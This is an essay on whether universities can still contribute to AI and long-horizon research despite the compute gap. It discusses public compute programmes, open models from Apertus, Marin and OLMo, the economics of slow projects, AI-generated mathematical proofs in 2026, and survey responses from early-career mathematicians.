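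Muon is one success, though, and people remember it because it worked. The Tencent results give a better estimate of the odds. Only one or two of the 19 changes tested were useful, and all 19 had already done well enough for someone to publish them. The two lasting exceptions from 2021, SwiGLU and the sparse mixture of experts, don't support Raffel's argument much here, since both came from Google.

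Hybrid models are a more mixed case. They replace some of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text. The computation these recurrent layers need grows only in proportion to the text's length. Mamba, an influential recurrent design from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, appeared in December 2023. Early hybrids lost popularity partly because they fell behind when developers made them larger, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that by 2026 the Allen Institute had trained a 7-billion-weight hybrid that outperformed its ordinary transformer in a controlled comparison.

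Raffel is right that small-scale ideas can scale, but somebody with a larger computer had to find out which ones did, and for the hybrids this took more than two years. A university group can do part of that work by training a method at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows or shrinks as the models get larger. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, has published models for this purpose, described in its *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Their training runs range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. The team used the smaller runs to forecast the largest run's final error, and registered the forecast in advance. Eight H100s would need roughly a day for a run of 3 × 10²⁰ operations and about a year for the largest one.

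### Shared computers

The US government's main attempt to close the gap is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF began as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on computers that government centres and companies provide. The companies include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). NSF counts more than 800 NAIRR research projects so far.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent. In September it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year for a website, training, support and coordination. The partners still provide the computing, and a company can stop contributing. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6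 billion over six years. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill this year to establish NAIRR in law.

NAIRR spreads its computing over hundreds of groups, which suits small and medium-sized experiments. To train a large model, one team needs most of a supercomputer for months.

### Open models from universities and nonprofits

Three projects have trained fairly large language models and published the data and code along with the weights, so that other researchers can see how the models were made.

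| Project | Where | Size of its larger models | Computing or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 70 billion weights | More than 10 million chip-hours, shared with other models |
| Marin | Begun at Stanford | 32 billion | Google's TPU chips; no published budget |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Seattle | 32 billion | Philanthropy, plus $152 million over five years from NSF and Nvidia |

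Apertus came out in September 2025. According to Swisscom (2025), the Swiss supercomputing centre provided the chip-hours on its Alps machine, with contributions from the telephone company Swisscom and the ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities. The chip-hours total nearly five times what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, yet OpenAI's model does much better on reasoning tests. The comparison is unfair to the Swiss team because its total includes models for particular scientific fields and OpenAI's leaves out the earlier models that gpt-oss-120b learned from. Still, a university that got a frontier lab's computers tomorrow would lack the lab's experience and much of its data.

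Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the leaders of the Swiss team, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Version 1.5, from July 2026, also accepts images and audio (CSCS, 2026). The canton of Ticino uses the smaller model, with 8 billion weights, to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. A Basel news site uses Apertus to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament.

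**Marin** needed only one person on most days to keep its 32-billion-weight run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Marin's own account of the run reports that the model's error kept jumping up suddenly, far more often than in the 8-billion-weight version. The team eventually fixed this by adding QK-Norm, which keeps the numbers going into the attention calculation within a fixed range. In the Tencent test, QK-Norm raised accuracy by half a point, too little to remain significant after the correction for luck, so someone working only with small models would have had little reason to think it mattered.

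**OLMo** comes from Ai2, a nonprofit that works closely with the University of Washington. *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reported that the model matched Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of the same size at a third of the training cost. The model also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests, the first with fully public data and code to do so. *Olmo 3* followed that November.

The people who built it then began to leave. Ali Farhadi, the institute's chief executive, resigned in March 2026, and by May at least ten former staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team, the Seattle news site GeekWire reports. Farhadi and two other researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, kept their university posts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Bill Hilf, who chairs the institute's board, said training extremely large models is "really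 hard" for a nonprofit. The institute's main funder had also stopped giving it a yearly budget and begun to judge individual proposals, which makes it harder to promise researchers several years of support.

Lambert left as well. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert wrote that public recipes for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, are about as far behind the companies' recipes as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing. Lambert had led much of Ai2's work on these recipes, so the departures are probably one reason for the gap.

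Ai2 switched on the first machines from its $152 million award in the same month that GeekWire counted the departures, so money for computers was not the immediate shortage. Noah Smith, a University of Washington professor, still leads the project the award funds. Ai2 has also kept publishing. In October it released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models. On November 30 it released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with copies saved at many points during training.

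Ai2 designed Olmicro for studying how abilities develop as a model grows and trains. A student can take a copy saved halfway through training, change the data or settings, and see how this affects the rest of the run. Based on the Pythia timings, training a model of about that size from scratch would take 71 days on four A100s, so starting from a saved copy lets a student run many more experiments. A 32-billion-weight model is too large for most university groups to retrain, even when every file is public.

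## The argument that universities should work on long horizons

Universities can't match companies' computing power, so people often advise them to compete by doing long-horizon research. This advice rests on five premises, but its supporters usually defend only one or two.

1. Some valuable ideas need ten years or more. The National Research Council's committees made this case with their tire-tracks charts.
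2. Companies will not fund enough of these ideas. Nelson argued this in 1959.
3. Universities can. Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, wrote in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects" working on subjects they choose. In the *Nature* comment reposted on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier likewise say that academic networks serve "a purpose beyond next quarter's profits".
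4. Somebody uses the results. Mynatt's committee traced more than 800 examples in computing.
5. The results arrive soon enough to matter. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, defended work with "no hope at all of becoming practical for decades", even if AI systems take over research much sooner.

The argument depends on all five claims being true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, and thinks they are independent, should give only a 33% chance that all five are true.

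### Ideas that need a decade

Continuous dictation reached the market 25 years after James Baker's first work on speech, so some valuable ideas clearly take more than ten years. Funders also need to know how often long-horizon work succeeds, which the tire-tracks charts can't show because they leave out failures.

Suppose a country starts 1,000 ten-year projects and 9,000 two-year projects, and that 20 of the long ones and 90 of the short ones lead to something important. The long projects succeeded twice as often, 2% of the time against 1%, even though 82% of the successes came from short projects. A historian who studied only the successes could miss this and conclude that patience is overrated. But if a long project costs five times as much as a short one, the same money produces two and a half times as many successes when spent on short projects. Long projects are then the better investment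 only if each of their successes is worth more than two and a half times as much as a short project's.

A fair count would start with every project that a funder approved in, say, 1995, before anyone knew which would work. It would follow them all for about 25 years and record how long the applicants expected to wait for results, what each project cost, and what, if anything, came of it. It would also need a comparison group that got less money, since some of the ideas would have appeared anyway.

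Pierre Azoulay, who led the Howard Hughes study, came fairly close to this for medicine in a 2019 paper with three other economists. The rules of the National Institutes of Health sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. The economists used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million of grants leads to 2.7 more company patents. The estimate includes money spent on failed projects, but it doesn't separate slow projects from quick ones.

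Some ideas also take a decade to become useful without needing a decade of work. Mixtures of experts became useful only after 32 years, when models were large enough, and a group that had started working on them in 2010 would probably have been in time.

Economists have measured the delay between research and its use in several ways:

- Edwin Mansfield asked research executives at 76 large American firms about their new products. They said that about 11% of those introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have come much later without recent academic research, and that the average delay from the research to the product was about seven years. In a later survey covering 1986 to 1994, the share was 15% and the delay about six years.
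- James Adams estimated in 1990 that academic science takes roughly 20 years to show up in the productivity of industry.
- Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million papers in *The Dual Frontier*. They found that 80% of the papers that anyone had cited led to a patent through some chain of citations, typically two to four steps long. Computer science papers tended to be close to patents, and pure mathematics far from them.

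If each step in such a chain takes about five years, the patent comes 10 to 20 years after the paper. But a chain is weak evidence that the inventor needed the paper. If ten later papers cite each paper, the original has a thousand descendants after three steps, and a patent will often cite one of them. The 80% figure also leaves out papers that nobody cited. Mansfield's surveys come closer to measuring whether inventions depended on the research, but executives may not know where their engineers got an idea, and the surveys cover only products that reached the market.

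### What companies leave alone

Companies can easily afford long-horizon research. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, and Sanders and Schneier expected them to spend $650 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres. One per cent of the 2026 figure would equal about three-quarters of the National Science Foundation's budget.

Companies also have reasons to fund some long-horizon work. Investors have backed slow, risky projects when success could make them very rich, and companies sometimes pay for basic research that they can't sell. In October 2026 OpenAI gave away solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Nobody can patent a theorem, so Arrow's theory predicts that a company would leave this work to others. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) observes that AI companies have started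 using mathematics to test their models. The theorems are also good publicity for the models that proved them, so the company still benefits.

The premise is most likely to hold for ideas that would weaken the companies' position or make poor publicity. Raffel started a programme on collaborative machine learning, which aims to let scattered groups build powerful models together without a large company. A former colleague at Google told Raffel that this was a good subject for a university because large companies would not work on it.

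### Whether universities can wait

Tenure gives professors freedom and security, but the Howard Hughes evidence suggests that long bets pay off better when patient money comes with them.

The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to make medicines from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that build proteins. She could not win grants, and the university demoted her in 1995. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman, an immunologist there, showed how to alter the molecule so that it provokes a much weaker immune reaction. Covid-19 vaccines used the method 15 years later, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

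*Artificial Intelligence and Non-Utilitiarian Human Activity* (2026), an essay by a computer scientist, treats Karikó's demotion as evidence that universities pay people for the money they bring in, whatever principles they profess. That criticism is fair, but she could continue her work because another professor with a laboratory wanted to work with her. A large university has hundreds of people who can each decide to support an unpopular project, while a company usually has a few.

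The essay also quotes Yannis Smaragdakis, a professor at the University of Athens, who told PhD students in 2019 that they were better placed than professors to go deep into a problem, because professors have too many other things to do. Students bear most of the loss when a long project fails, so a university that wanted more long projects would have to protect students as well as professors.

### Who uses the results

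In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta described a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research, in fields including chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. Then computers got faster, and general methods that could use the extra power, mainly search and learning, overtook those programs. Sutton wrote that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, although it grows enormously in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

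Suppose computing power doubles every two years for the same price. A group spends six years developing a specialised method that will perform as well as a general method with four times today's computing power. The general method reaches that performance after four years, two years before the group finishes.

Sohl-Dickstein, a diffusion researcher now at Anthropic, gives image recognition as the standard example. Academics spent whole careers designing the features a program should look for in a picture, and larger networks trained on more data made that work irrelevant. The runner-up to AlexNet in 2012 used such features. But people had been using them for about a decade by then, for example to join photographs into panoramas, so the work was useful before something better replaced it.

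The lesson is a warning against slow work on methods that more computing power will replace, but a good argument for slow work on methods that improve with computing power. Universities have a strong record on the second kind. Their researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1990s, and Sutton spent decades on reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo later used. It is hard to tell the two kinds of method apart in advance, as Vapnik's lost bet against neural networks shows.

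Raffel agrees that scale often makes small improvements irrelevant, but objects that people who call academic work useless generally mean that it won't improve a product or make a company money. Much of the work in Raffel's lab is deliberately of no use to industry. Some of the newer work addresses the risks of AI, and Raffel describes such research as "often directionally opposed to industry". Raffel doesn't object to academics who want to improve frontier models, but suggests that they might do it better inside a company.

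This is a good reply to anyone who counts only commercial use. Regulators, hospitals and volunteer groups can be users too, and tire-tracks charts that end in billion-dollar industries leave them out. But taxpayers can ask whether the volunteers use the work, and Sutton's warning applies to volunteers as well, since their computers also get faster. Long-horizon work needs an eventual user unless its funder simply wants to know the answer.

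### Whether the results arrive in time

If AI systems do most research within a few years, a project due to finish in 2036 may be out of date long before then. In the August 2025 talk, Sohl-Dickstein told scientists to plan for two to five more years of contributing intellectually. The faster AI improves, the shorter a project has to be. Otherwise someone can spend two years on a problem that they could have solved in three days if they had waited until the end of those two years to start.

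Sohl-Dickstein therefore recommended ambitious, targeted projects in fairly large teams. He said that this discourages open-ended exploration, which he found "horrifying" but probably true. In his slides, he advises academics who stay in universities to do something they could do only there. He also suggests work that will still matter when machine intelligence is very cheap, such as collecting data or asking new questions.

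Sohl-Dickstein's advice about risk is more favorable to long bets. People often choose a project they care about less because it is more likely to succeed. He argued that if AI is going to disrupt every career anyway, the safe choice is no longer very safe, so people may as well try for the best outcome.

Suppose a project would take eight years at today's speed, and AI doubles the speed of research every year. A group that starts now and always uses the newest tools finishes in about 2.7 years, while a group that waits two years finishes about 3.3 years from now. Starting two years earlier therefore brings the result forward by roughly six and a half months. That may be worth a great deal for a cancer drug but very little for most theses, though the project would still be worth doing at some point. The doubling rate is hypothetical, and an early start would gain much more if progress were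 slower.

#### Starting work for AI systems to finish

Nesov thinks early work can also guide future AI systems in what to work on. He was writing about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. An unfinished line of research can become a prompt for an AI system. If people have already worked out the main questions, the system can take over from there, and they won't have to rely as much on its judgement about what to study.

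In Nesov's view, researchers should make as much partial progress as possible in the years or months before AI systems take over the research. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Research on the inner workings of today's models is more likely to be useful soon, so it needs this justification less. The argument doesn't depend on AI progress being slow.

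One reader replied that short timelines make long-horizon research perhaps ten times less useful, and suspected that people who had invested years in theory would find the argument for it attractive whether or not it was true. Readers also objected that time spent on theory could instead go to testing existing systems or working on policy. A half-finished theory might also be wrong, they argued, and AI systems that started from it could entrench the mistake.

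Another objection was that if the most capable AI researchers run on a few companies' computers, they will study whatever those companies' leaders want. On this view, human researchers should spend part of their time persuading the companies that their work matters. A different reader answered that several companies had similar models and only one of them needed to sell access. Others replied that companies might keep their best models to themselves, because the models were dangerous or because it was more profitable to use them than to sell access. If progress speeds up, being 90 days behind could become a very large disadvantage.

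The most basic objection was that nobody should hand alignment research to an AI system that may be misaligned. One supporter of Nesov's argument partly answered this by saying that people should first learn how to check whether an approach works, which would be long-horizon work with an immediate use.

#### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI systems have begun to solve problems that people spent decades on, so mathematics is a fairly good test of Nesov's idea. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers that an internal model had produced on 372 open problems, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers roughly one in eleven. Dent (2026) explains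 in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from one prompt to one AI agent.

People had supplied the questions. In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions another problem from the release, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Without years of human work to decide which questions mattered and to state them exactly, the model would have had much less to work on.

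It is less clear that the AI needed people's partial progress. The new result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread, came from combining two existing methods. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of Unique Games for many years, said that the AI proof of it uses a completely new and bizarre code. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a more natural proof along the lines people had been exploring. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the mathematician Olle Häggström worked without success on percolation problems, which concern how connected paths form in random networks. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) lists five papers from the release that solve such problems.

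The proofs are also relevant to the readers' objections. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, which a university could afford, but universities could not use the model because OpenAI had kept it internal. Trusting the results was less of a problem, since 42% came with complete proofs that the program Lean can check. Lean is a good example of the value of patience, because work on it began long before AI could write such proofs. However, Lean can check a proof about agents but not whether its definitions describe any real AI system, so alignment theory will still need people who can judge that.

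The pace of AI progress is hard on anyone planning a slow project. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Someone who set out in October to spend two years improving OpenAI's partial result would have had about six weeks before the full proof appeared. Three days after Aaronson's post, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). That question, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s.

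#### What 268 young mathematicians said

Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8, 2026. Of these, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost everyone answered before the October 6 release. The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The researchers call it an informal temperature check.

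The written comments are more useful for judging long-horizon work. One person had dropped at least two projects because they worried that AI might solve a well-known conjecture after they had spent months on it. Another worried about losing the motivation for projects that take years. Several had become reluctant to talk about unfinished work. One said that publishing partial results was no longer possible because someone else could quickly use AI to prove the full result.

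That last change could do a lot of damage. Students have usually protected themselves on long projects by publishing the parts as they go. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that AI solves the problem first. A one-year project then has a 69% chance of finishing before AI does, but a four-year project has only a 23% chance. If AI gets there first and the student can't publish the parts either, the student has nothing to show for years of work. Nesov's plan has the same weakness, because it relies on people writing down unfinished ideas for others to use.

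Other respondents had gained from AI. Some spent less time on technical details and more on the overall shape of their subject, and one said that AI had made unsolved problems less daunting. One person had been getting more done but was more pessimistic, and expected AI to become better than people at choosing problems within about a year.

Mathematics may be a poor guide to subjects where thinking is only part of the work. One of Nesov's readers pointed out that research on ageing consists largely of collecting data about very slow changes in the body. Faster thinking can't speed up those changes, but an AI system could learn a good deal from 20 years of records if someone has collected them. Studying how children who grow up with AI tutors do as adults also requires years of data collection. A university that starts such a study now will have data in 2036 that no AI system could have produced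 quickly, and the data will be useful regardless of when AI systems take over the rest of research.

### Other jobs for universities

Some people who want to protect universities want them to do more urgent work. Sanders and Schneier value curiosity, but they also want academics to criticise companies independently and to build technology for the public, as the Swiss team did with Apertus. They want universities to reward professors for advising governments, maintaining free software and helping nonprofits, and to protect professors from pressure by companies and politicians.

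Independent testing of AI models and advising officials, like long-horizon work, need people whose income doesn't depend on a company's next product. But they conflict with long-horizon work in how they use time. A test is most useful while people are using the model, and companies replace their models every few months. A professor who spends two days a week advising officials also has less time for a ten-year problem. Sanders and Schneier also favour committees to distribute money and set priorities. Committees make decisions fairer but can be bad for unusual ideas, as Capecchi found when reviewers told him to drop his best project.

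Bharat Chandar and Frazier, writing in Lawfare in September 2026, are more concerned with keeping experts outside the companies. They call the concentration of AI knowledge in companies the "Silicon Tower". They report that researchers at OpenAI use models months ahead of those available to the public, and that the median researcher there has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Knowledge of such systems goes out of date quickly, so a professor who wants to stay useful to a regulator has to keep studying the companies' latest releases.

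Yoshua Bengio wants safety researchers to leave the companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of October 8, Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes comes second to releasing the next model. His alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, but Bengio says it and similar groups lack time and people.

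Someone who agrees with Bengio about the danger would probably not start a ten-year project, except perhaps one meant for AI systems to finish. A university would also compete with LawZero for the same researchers. Bengio's work with CIFAR is a standard example of long-term funding that produced valuable results. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier to people who warned about the risks. The argument for long-horizon work depends on the assumption that valuable results will do more good than harm.

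Universities also train people, which companies do much less of. *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Utilitiarian Human Activity* warns that universities that treat PhD students as a way of producing papers will replace them with machines that produce papers faster. It quotes the social scientist Levente Littvay, who used AI for work that would normally have gone to a junior collaborator and regretted taking away that opportunity. A respondent to the mathematics survey feared that administrators would choose $2,000 of computing over a $40,000 postdoc.

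A good training project and a good long bet have different requirements. A beginner needs a problem that will probably work, so that they learn to finish something, even if an AI system could solve it in minutes. One mathematician in the survey wrote a first paper because an older student needed someone to do simple, tedious calculations. The calculations would be easy for AI now, but the beginner learned a lot from them, and the older student became a mentor for the rest of the PhD.
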